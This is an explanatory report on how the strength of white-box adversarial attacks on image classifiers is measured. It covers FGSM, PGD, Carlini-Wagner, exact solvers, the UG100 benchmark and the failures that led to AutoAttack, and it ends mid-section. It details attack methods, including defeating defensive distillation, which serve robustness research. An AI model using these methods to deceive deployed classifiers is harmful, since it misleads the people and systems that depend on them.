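# How the strength of white-box adversarial attacks is measured, and what changes on time series, audio and other sensor data

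## White-box attacks and the measures of their strength

An adversarial attack on a classifier changes an input slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The changed photograph or recording may seem identical to the original to a person. Battista Biggio and colleagues computed such changes from the gradients of trained machine-learning models in 2013, when many researchers still hoped that non-linear models would resist them. Christian Szegedy and colleagues soon showed that deep neural networks were vulnerable to such changes too. The wider field, for which the US standards institute NIST publishes an official vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), also includes attacks that corrupt the training data. The attacks described here change only the input to a trained model.

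Researchers use white-box attacks mostly to measure how large a change to its input a classifier can withstand. They run an attack and record how large a change it needs to succeed. This result depends on the attack as well as the classifier. A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, so anyone who wants to compare two classifiers first needs a way to compare attacks.

### Inside the classifier

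A classifier takes a list of d numbers, x, such as pixel brightnesses or successive sensor readings, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people treat as probabilities. A loss function L(x, y) measures how poorly the output matches the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

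Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it. To choose that change, the attack computes the input gradient, ∇L(x, y), which lists the rate at which the loss rises with each coordinate of the input. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give all d rates, however large the image. Each pass counts as one query, the usual unit for measuring an attack's computation.

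In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used a margin as the attack's objective instead of cross-entropy. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits, and it is negative exactly when the model errs. It is easier to optimise because logits respond to the input more linearly than probabilities do.

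A white-box attack can read all the model's parameters and compute gradients through it. Few real attackers have that much access, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies granting it by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The paper adds that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while the reverse does not hold. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls the assumption realistic as well as conservative, because an attacker who can only submit inputs to a model can train a substitute on its answers, attack the substitute with full access, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original model.

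White-box testing is useful even when no one is attacking the system. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, as Carlini and colleagues calculate, and will probably report that the system never fails. A search guided by the gradient is much more likely to find the bad case.

### How small is small

The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the changed input and the original. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The L0 norm counts the coordinates that changed (for colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels). The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, L2 is Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest change to any one coordinate. A perturbation with a small L0 norm may change a few pixels drastically, while one with a small L∞ norm can change every pixel slightly. The budget, ε, is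 the largest size an attack may use. Papers express it on different scales, which often causes confusion. A budget of 8 on pixel values from 0 to 255 is the same as 8/255, or about 0.031, on values from 0 to 1.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies a budget by the precision of the sensor. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. In practice, budgets exceeded this limit almost immediately. The same paper uses 0.25 on handwritten digits because people can still read them. The upper limit is an L∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, where no classifier can do better than guessing.

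Norms are convenient, but Carlini and Wagner say that none of them measures human perception perfectly, and Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting highly limited. The latter still defend it, arguing that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They add that the right measure, and how large a change to allow, depend on the task. For example, a malware author can make large changes as long as the program still works.

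### Two goals and two problems

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. The difference matters most when there are many classes, as in ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand of them. There, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. For that reason, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also uses an attack that targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so that a dog might be labelled an aeroplane.

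A successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted attack, so the untargeted problem cannot be harder than the targeted one. In practice, targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, because lowering the correct class's score is a different computation from raising a wrong class's score. The choice of target also affects the results, so Carlini and Wagner report them for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target.

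With the goal settled, an attack can solve either of two optimisation problems:

- Most damage within a budget: maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Smallest perturbation that causes an error: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ.

In both, x + δ must remain a valid input, with pixel values between 0 and 1. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient attacks into these two families, called fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks in this report. PGD, described next, is the standard fixed-budget attack, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is the best-known minimum-norm one. A larger perturbation allows a more confident error. Fixed-budget attacks limit the perturbation's size and seek the most confident error within that limit, while minimum-norm attacks seek the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

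### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the simplest fixed-budget attack. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by treating the loss as a straight-line function near x, so that L(x + δ, y) is roughly L(x, y) plus the dot product of ∇L with δ. If each coordinate may move by at most ε, the best move is obvious: push every coordinate by the full ε, upwards where its gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative. This gives

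x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The predicted increase in loss is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The attack takes two queries in total.

Its weakness is that it commits the entire budget on the strength of a gradient measured at the starting point. The basic iterative method, BIM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes small steps and measures the gradient afresh each time:

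1. Start at the original input, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip: bring back any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat from step 2.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" uses a step size α of 1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and sets the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for a budget ε of 8.

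Projected gradient descent, PGD, adds a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began from a uniformly random point within the budget and then repeated

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))),

where Π, the projection, returns the nearest point within the budget. For L∞ the projection is the same clipping as in BIM. For L2 it shrinks the perturbation to length ε whenever it has grown longer. Carlini and colleagues regard BIM and PGD as nearly identical apart from the random start, and advise against running both as though they were independent tests.

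PGD starts from a random point because the gradient at the original input can mislead and the loss has many separate local maxima within the budget. Running the attack from several starting points and keeping the result that is worst for the model guards against a poor start. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the maxima it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD.

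The heights are similar but not equal, and their own results show that the difference matters. They trained a network on PGD-perturbed images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, a technique called adversarial training. With a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 90.4% under 20 restarts of those 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 restarts of 100 steps. The same network's error rate more than doubled because the attack used about 4,000 queries per image instead of 2.

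The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the budget was 8 out of 255.

| Attack on one CIFAR-10 network | Model that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
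| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that flips the decision can be found without a search. The classifier computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, and decides by the sign of that score. Suppose the weights are w = (2, −1, 1) and an input has a score of 0.8. What is the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero, where the decision flips?

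Under L∞, every coordinate may move by the same amount t. Moving each in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 2t + t + t = 4t, so the required drop of 0.8 needs t = 0.2. L1 measures total movement, so the attacker should change only the first coordinate, which has the largest weight. That lowers the score by 2 per unit, so the perturbation has size 0.4. Under L2, the best direction is directly opposite the weight vector, whose length is √6, or about 2.449. The perturbation then has size 0.8 / 2.449, or about 0.327.

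All three answers come from one rule, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out: divide the score by the dual norm of the weights. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L∞ and L1 are each other's duals and L2 is its own. The reason is Hölder's inequality, by which a perturbation δ can change the score by at most ‖w‖q times ‖δ‖p. No perturbation smaller than 0.8 / ‖w‖q can therefore reach zero, and the ones just described attain that limit. (The rule ignores the valid range of the input; a coordinate already near 0 may have no room to move.)

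| Perturbation | L∞ size | L2 size | L1 size | L0 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | **0.2** | 0.346 | 0.6 | 3 |
| (−0.267, 0.133, −0.133) | 0.267 | **0.327** | 0.533 | 3 |
| (−0.4, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 1 |

Each perturbation is the best possible under one of these three norms, but others do better under the remaining two. A comparison of attack strength therefore means little without a stated norm.

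For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds the perturbation that lowers the score most within the budget. With a budget of 0.15 it lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2 and fails, so no other perturbation within that budget could have succeeded. High-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable because the effects of many small changes add up. If the weights have average magnitude m and there are n coordinates, an L∞ budget of ε shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no coordinate changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

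Deep networks lack such a formula because their weights on the input are not constant. A network built from the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums through unchanged, is linear only within separate regions of the input space. When the input crosses from one region into the next, some units switch on or off and the effective weights change. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. These results count against Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, which FGSM's success had seemed to support, that networks are close enough to linear for the changes in weights not to matter much.

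The linear formula is a fair guide to which networks are fragile, although it does not give the distance to the nearest error. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found a close empirical relation between the average size of a network's input gradient and its vulnerability. It also proved that for many standard architectures, before training, the L1 norm of that gradient grows with the square root of the input dimension.

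DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the formula repeatedly. At each step it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point and takes the exact step for that approximation, stopping when the label changes. Its inventors acknowledge that the result is not guaranteed to be the smallest perturbation, but it came much closer than FGSM. On one small MNIST network, the average L2 perturbation, as a fraction of the image's L2 norm, was 0.2 for DeepFool, 0.25 for an older and much slower optimiser, and 1.0 for FGSM. The comparison somewhat disadvantages FGSM, which spreads its changes over every pixel to suit L∞ but was measured here in L2.

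### Turning attacks into numbers

Suppose an attack returns a distance for each test input, which is the size of the smallest successful perturbation it found. An input the model already misclassifies has distance 0. The attack success rate at budget ε is the share of inputs with a distance of at most ε, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs that remain. With five inputs at distances 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20, the success rate at a budget of 0.04 is 60% and robust accuracy is 40%. The median perturbation size is 0.03, the smallest budget at which the success rate is at least 50%.

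An attack's success rate depends on which inputs are counted. Cinà and colleagues divide by the whole dataset, so inputs that the model misclassified before the attack count as successes. Other papers count only inputs that the model first classified correctly. For the CIFAR-10 network above, whose accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8% under 20-step PGD, the success rate is 54.2% by the first convention and about 47.5% by the second.

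A single number also leaves out much of an attack's performance. If the attack in the five-input example had returned 0.9 instead of 0.20 for the last input, neither the median nor the robust accuracy at 0.04 would have changed. The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. It starts at the model's clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows, and a stronger attack produces a lower curve. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the entire curve once the distances it finds are sorted, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget or a search over budgets for each input.

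The curve also matters for comparing models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the curves of two models can cross, so which model is more robust can depend on the budget chosen.

Plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget can also expose a weak attack. When Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM against an ImageNet classifier, accuracy fell by half at the smallest budget, 2 out of 255, and then stayed roughly level until the budget reached 32. The iterative method lowered accuracy further at every budget below 48, so FGSM was missing errors that a better attack could find.

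### What a failed attack is worth

Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the model on the perturbed input. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial input within the perturbation budget, or the attack may have missed one.

Every distance an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the true distance to the nearest error, and every measured robustness curve lies on or above the true one. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on the distance, and Carlini and Wagner note that such proofs are much harder to obtain. Uesato and colleagues make the same point in terms of loss. The goal is to measure the worst loss near each input, averaged over inputs, but papers report the loss that a particular attack reached. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. Testing on more images does not remove this bias, which ordinary test error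 does not have.

A defence's measured accuracy can fall sharply under a stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues re-examined published defences and found that one kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they reran the kind of attack its designers had used, but less than 10% under a stronger one. Another, which cleaned ImageNet pictures before classifying them, fell from 75% to zero. For adversarial training, stronger attacks lowered the bound on accuracy only slightly from 47%.

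Gradient masking often makes a model seem more robust than it is. The model's gradients are missing, extremely small or very noisy, so PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem with an attack that needs no gradients. It adds and subtracts a small random pattern of positive and negative changes across all coordinates, compares the two losses, and averages over many such patterns to estimate the direction in which the loss increases. A white-box attacker can do everything this method can and more, so if the gradient-free attack succeeds more often than a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably masked.

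Carlini and colleagues list other warning signs: a larger budget lowers the success rate, many steps do no better than one, or an unlimited budget fails to reach 100% success. If doubling the number of steps changes the result, the attack has not converged. They also warn that a worthless defence can pass every test on their list, and that no attack is the strongest against all models.

Each distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, so an evaluator can safely tighten the estimate by running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each input. AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, applies this idea at a single budget. The optimality score uses it to grade one attack against the best results from a pool of attacks. The pooled result is still an upper bound, and the true minimum may be smaller.

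### Two things called transfer

An adversarial input made for one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. This property, called transferability, makes the substitute-model attack possible. Transfer works better when the models are more alike, as the last rows of the CIFAR-10 table show. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Images made on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and images made on a copy trained only on clean images reduced it to 86.0%, barely below its accuracy without an attack. An evaluator who had only the last figure would have thought the network nearly invulnerable. Uesato and colleagues therefore treat transferred inputs as a realistic threat but a poor test, because a model can resist them and still have no accuracy left under direct attack.

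Transferring an attack can also mean applying a method developed on images to other data, such as speech or heart recordings. The attacker reuses only the method, computing new gradients through a new classifier and making new inputs. Carlini and colleagues expected audio to be the easiest place to start, since a recording, like an image, is a long list of mostly continuous numbers. The PGD update needs only a loss with usable gradients and a set of permitted perturbations, so it isn't specific to images. But the permitted set has to be chosen again for the new data, because an L∞ limit of 8/255 has no obvious meaning for a heartbeat.

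## Attacks checked against provably smallest perturbations

An attack that finds smaller perturbations than another is stronger, but both may still be far from the smallest perturbation that exists. On small networks, an exact solver can compute that minimum and prove that nothing smaller works, so attacks can be compared against it. Most of these comparisons have involved the Carlini-Wagner attack, for years the usual standard of strength.

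### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The attack seeks the smallest perturbation that makes a model output a chosen class t. The condition "the model outputs t" is either true or false, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss f that reaches zero exactly when t wins, and added that loss to the distance as a penalty. For L2 the problem becomes

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of t, 0).

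Once t wins, the penalty disappears and only the distance is left to minimise, so the search shrinks the perturbation until t barely wins.

Szegedy and colleagues had already used a penalty of this kind, with cross-entropy as the loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. With random target classes, the average L2 perturbation was 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.47 for the logit margin. The same margin computed from probabilities succeeded in only 44% of attempts.

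They trace the difference to the constant c. Probabilities hardly respond to small changes near the original image, so c must be enormous for the search to make progress there. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough for the start therefore makes the loss outweigh the distance term later on, and the search moves quickly towards whichever error is easiest to reach. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a single c works for the whole search.

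The linear classifier from the previous section, with a score of 0.8 and weights of length 2.449, illustrates the role of c. For a perturbation of length t in the best direction, the attack's objective is t² + c(0.8 − 2.449t) until the score reaches zero at t = 0.327. With c = 0.1, the objective is smallest at t = 0.122, where the score is still 0.5, so the attack fails. With c = 0.267, it is smallest at t = 0.327, the length of the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero. Any larger c gives the same answer here, but on a deep network it tends to give a larger perturbation. The attack therefore uses binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image.

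Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. PGD clips them, but clipping interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from step to step, such as Adam. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, so they wrote the changed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and optimised w.

L0 and L∞ need workarounds. For L0, the attack runs the L2 version repeatedly and each time freezes the pixel that contributed least. For L∞, the norm's gradient acts only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks that change while another grows. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each success.

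### Why it became the reference

Under L0 and L2, Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded, with perturbations two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target class, its perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also broke defensive distillation, then a leading defence, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, here 100, and removes the division afterwards. This makes the logits roughly a hundred times larger than usual, so the softmax saturates and its gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, an effect called gradient masking. The Carlini-Wagner attack works on the logits directly and succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the average L2 perturbation for random targets was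 2.2, compared with 1.76 on an undefended network.

The L∞ version performed less well. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, it needed an average perturbation of 0.0092, compared with 0.0078 for the older basic iterative method. Several of the exact tests below use L∞, so they do not test the attack in its strongest form.

### How a solver finds the true minimum

Finding the smallest perturbation within one linear region of a ReLU network is a routine calculation. Searching all the regions is hard because each corresponds to a different combination of units being on or off, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 5 × 10²¹ for 72 units. Exact solvers succeed by ruling out most combinations without checking them individually.

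*Reluplex* (2017) extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input and corrects the mismatch later. As the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, this postpones the choice between on and off, often until it is no longer needed, though the worst case remains exponential. Reluplex determines whether any adversarial input lies within distance r of x, and a binary search over r then finds the minimum distance. If an attack has found an adversarial input at distance 0.2, the search tests 0.1, then 0.05 or 0.15, and eight tests narrow the minimum to within 0.001.

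Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, minimised the distance directly. Their solver, MIPVerify, gives each ReLU a switch a that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0, which is how a ReLU behaves. The solver first lets switches such as a take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance. It then fixes the switches one by one and abandons any branch whose lower bound exceeds the distance to the closest adversarial input found so far. When the overall lower bound equals that distance, that input is provably the closest.

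Many units need no switch, because no permitted perturbation can push their input across zero. One MNIST network had 4,804 ReLUs, but only 121 on average could change state under an L∞ budget of 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. Its training had made it easy to verify. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 such units and took 136 seconds per image. MIPVerify was still 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

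No solver is likely to be fast on every network. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether an adversarial input exists within a given budget is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers. Because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, they could build networks for which finding an adversarial input means finding values that make the formula true. An attack that always found an adversarial input when one existed would therefore solve 3SAT, a standard logic problem with no known efficient method.

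*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding the largest loss within a perturbation budget is also NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of about ln n of the smallest L1 perturbation, where n is the number of neurons. These are worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs need not resemble trained ones. An attack may still usually do well, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

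### Ninety runs on a tiny network

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) attacked 10 MNIST images, targeting each of the 9 wrong labels for every image. Their network had about 20,000 weights and 24 units in each hidden layer, and they tested a standard and an adversarially trained version. Each run started from an adversarial example found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, and Reluplex then searched for one closer to the original image.

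| Network and norm | Runs the solver finished | Average Carlini-Wagner distance | Average exact distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The paper's main figures are about 12% for L∞ and 6% for L1. The L1 figure comes only from the adversarially trained network, because just six runs finished on the standard network, too few to use. L1 runs are slow because each of the 784 pixels adds a ReLU constraint.

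Timeouts also affect the L∞ result. On the standard network, the average Carlini-Wagner distance was 0.042 for the finished runs and 0.063 for all 90, so the solver mostly finished when a misclassified input was close to the original. Including the unfinished runs lowers the average improvement to 6.0%, but only because the solver ran out of time to find closer inputs, so the true gap on those runs is unknown.

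In many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and converged to a worse local minimum. Starting descent a small step from the original image towards the true minimum was enough to find it, but random steps helped little. An attack's result may therefore stop improving with random restarts while it is still well above the minimum. Bad cases also clustered by image. For one image of a 9, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's, depending on the target class.

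Carlini, Katz and colleagues read the averages as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The averages fit that conjecture, but they hide much of the variation between individual cases. An attack that overestimates distances by the same proportion everywhere still compares models correctly, and the Carlini-Wagner attack came close to that here. On the 35 L∞ runs that finished for both networks, adversarial training multiplied the exact distance by 4.2, from 0.039 to 0.165, and the Carlini-Wagner distance by 4.3.

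*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) computes the exact minimum L2 perturbation for 50 MNIST images on two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 units and one with a second hidden layer of 15. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which works best in L2, produced perturbations that were on average 2.7% larger than the minimum on the first network and 6.9% larger on the second, and about 45% larger in the worst case on each. Perturbations from the older penalty attack of Szegedy and colleagues were 27% larger than the minimum on the first network but only 1.8% larger on the second, where they were smaller than Carlini-Wagner's. The ranking of two attacks can therefore reverse when a network gains a layer, even when both are measured against the exact minimum.

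### UG100: seven attacks and thousands of images

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger test under L∞. They used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine networks per dataset, made up of three architectures each trained in three ways. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. For every image, they ran seven attacks, kept the closest adversarial input, and compared it with the one MIPVerify found. They published both sets of inputs as a dataset called UG100.

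The pooled distances averaged 4.09% above the optimum on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. A straight line fitted between the pooled and exact distances had an R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, where 1 is a perfect fit, so an evaluator could correct most of the overestimate with a simple formula, at least on networks like these.

These figures exclude images that were hard for the solver. Marro and Lombardi first removed every image that crashed MIPVerify on any network, which left 2,241 for MNIST and 2,269 for CIFAR-10. They then dropped the cases without a proven optimum, on average 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10. They dropped none for one CIFAR-10 architecture but about 44% for another with standard training. If the same images are also hard for the attacks, the published gaps are too small.

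For all six architectures, the gap was also larger on the adversarially trained network than on the standard one, in the worst case 8.8% against 4.5%. The pool therefore slightly overestimates how much adversarial training helps. The 35 runs of Carlini, Katz and colleagues did not show this bias.

A single attack does much worse than the pool. The table gives the average excess over the exact distance when each method runs alone with its slower, more thorough settings.

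| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven pooled | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

(Each average covers only the images on which the method found an adversarial input. That was at least 99.5% everywhere except for the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10, at 92%.)

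DeepFool ranks fifth among the six gradient methods on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified input and follows the decision boundary inwards, is sensitive to its settings. With 200 steps and a larger step size, its excess on CIFAR-10 was 51%, a tenth of what it was with 5,000 very small steps. Yet on MNIST, removing this attack from the pool raised the pool's excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, a larger increase than removing any other attack caused. An attack with a poor average can still find the closest input on images where the others get stuck. The pool's 4.1% is therefore a poor guide to the error in a paper that ran only one attack.

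### From small networks to large ones

An attack that finds perturbations only slightly larger than the smallest possible can still greatly overestimate robust accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues checked MNIST networks of one architecture, each trained to resist perturbations within one of four L∞ budgets. For each network, they found the exact share of test images that it already misclassified or could be made to misclassify.

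| Budget | Errors PGD found | Errors that exist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At the largest budget, PGD would have measured robust accuracy as 60.8%, but the true figure was 51.0%. It mostly missed images whose nearest misclassified point lay just inside the budget. How much an attack overstates robust accuracy therefore depends on how many images lie near that limit, and an average distance gap does not show that number.

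Tjeng and colleagues also came close to an exact result for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs. At a budget of 8/255, PGD found errors on 76.5% of images, and the true figure was between 77.3% and 77.6%. This suggests that a network's size alone does not make PGD miss many errors. But the training that made this network easy to verify also left it misclassifying 73% of images with no attack, so the result is weak evidence about large networks that people would actually use.

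For those, the evidence is indirect. Croce and Hein compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with their own, which solves the problem exactly inside one linear region after another, on 18 networks with up to ten layers of 1,024 units. Their attack found the smaller perturbation on most images for 17 of the 18 networks. On average, the Carlini-Wagner perturbations were at most 9% larger. On individual images, they ranged from about a quarter of the size of Croce and Hein's to up to five times as large, so at each extreme one of the attacks exceeded the smallest possible perturbation by a factor of at least about four or five. These errors are far larger than those in the L2 tests on tiny networks, where the worst Carlini-Wagner case was 45%.

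An attack can also be checked without a solver, by comparing it with a version that has an extra restriction. A restriction cannot make the best possible attack stronger, so if the restricted version succeeds more often, the unrestricted one has missed some perturbations that would have worked. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compared L1 attacks with and without a cap on the change to any one pixel, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. In some settings the capped attack succeeded more often. For 700 images on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, this gap narrowed as the number of independent runs grew to five.

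These results support using strong attacks, preferably several pooled together, to estimate average distances on small networks. They do not justify assuming that the 2% or 4% figure holds for large networks, where the only available evidence suggests larger errors on individual images.

### Recent exact results, and data other than images

Exact solvers still serve as the reference on small problems. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) uses the mixed-integer optimum as the exact answer when it compares perturbations from verification methods that need less computation, on handwritten digits. Elsewhere, researchers use an attack to set one bound and a proof to set the other. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), PGD fooled two networks on 12% and 10% of inputs at a budget of 0.1, and the verifier proved that no attack could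 exceed 12% on either. The two bounds agree to the nearest percent for the first network and differ by two points for the second.

The attacks graded above were all tested on images, but the solvers have also been applied to other problems. *Reluplex* was tested mainly on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to prove safety properties rather than to grade attacks. *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible* (2025) searches for the smallest change in electricity demand that leaves a power grid with no workable generation plan. It raises a lower bound and lowers an upper bound until they meet. The target is an optimisation problem, but the logic of the proof is the same as for a trained classifier.

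The mixed-integer method can be applied to data other than images, provided the network is piecewise linear and the permitted perturbations can be described by linear inequalities. A small ReLU classifier of heartbeats or accelerometer readings would meet the first condition, and a limit on how fast a signal may change from one sample to the next would meet the second. Recurrent networks with sigmoid or tanh units, common in older speech recognisers, would not qualify because those functions are not piecewise linear.

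## AutoAttack and the re-testing of published defences

Exact solvers cannot handle most of the networks that published defences protect, so researchers judge those defences by attacking them. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups re-tested defences from leading machine-learning conferences and found that many had shown high robust accuracy because the attacks used to test them had failed for technical reasons. That work led to AutoAttack, a test that anyone could run without choosing settings.

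### How a strong attack fails

PGD needs a step size, a number of steps and a loss function, and a poor choice of any one can weaken the attack. With a budget of 8/255, ten steps of 0.5/255 from the original image can move a pixel by at most 5/255, so the attack never uses its whole budget. Steps of 16/255 are too large, because each one leaves every pixel at one edge or the other of its permitted range and the attack cannot reach the values in between.

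Running more iterations does not make up for a bad step size. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes. The loss tended to level off early, at a lower value than a better search reached. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

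The loss can fail too. On a very confident model, the cross-entropy gradient may round to zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow.

An evaluator can fix all of these by changing the attack. Gradient masking is harder to deal with because the fault lies in the model.

### Defences that break the gradient

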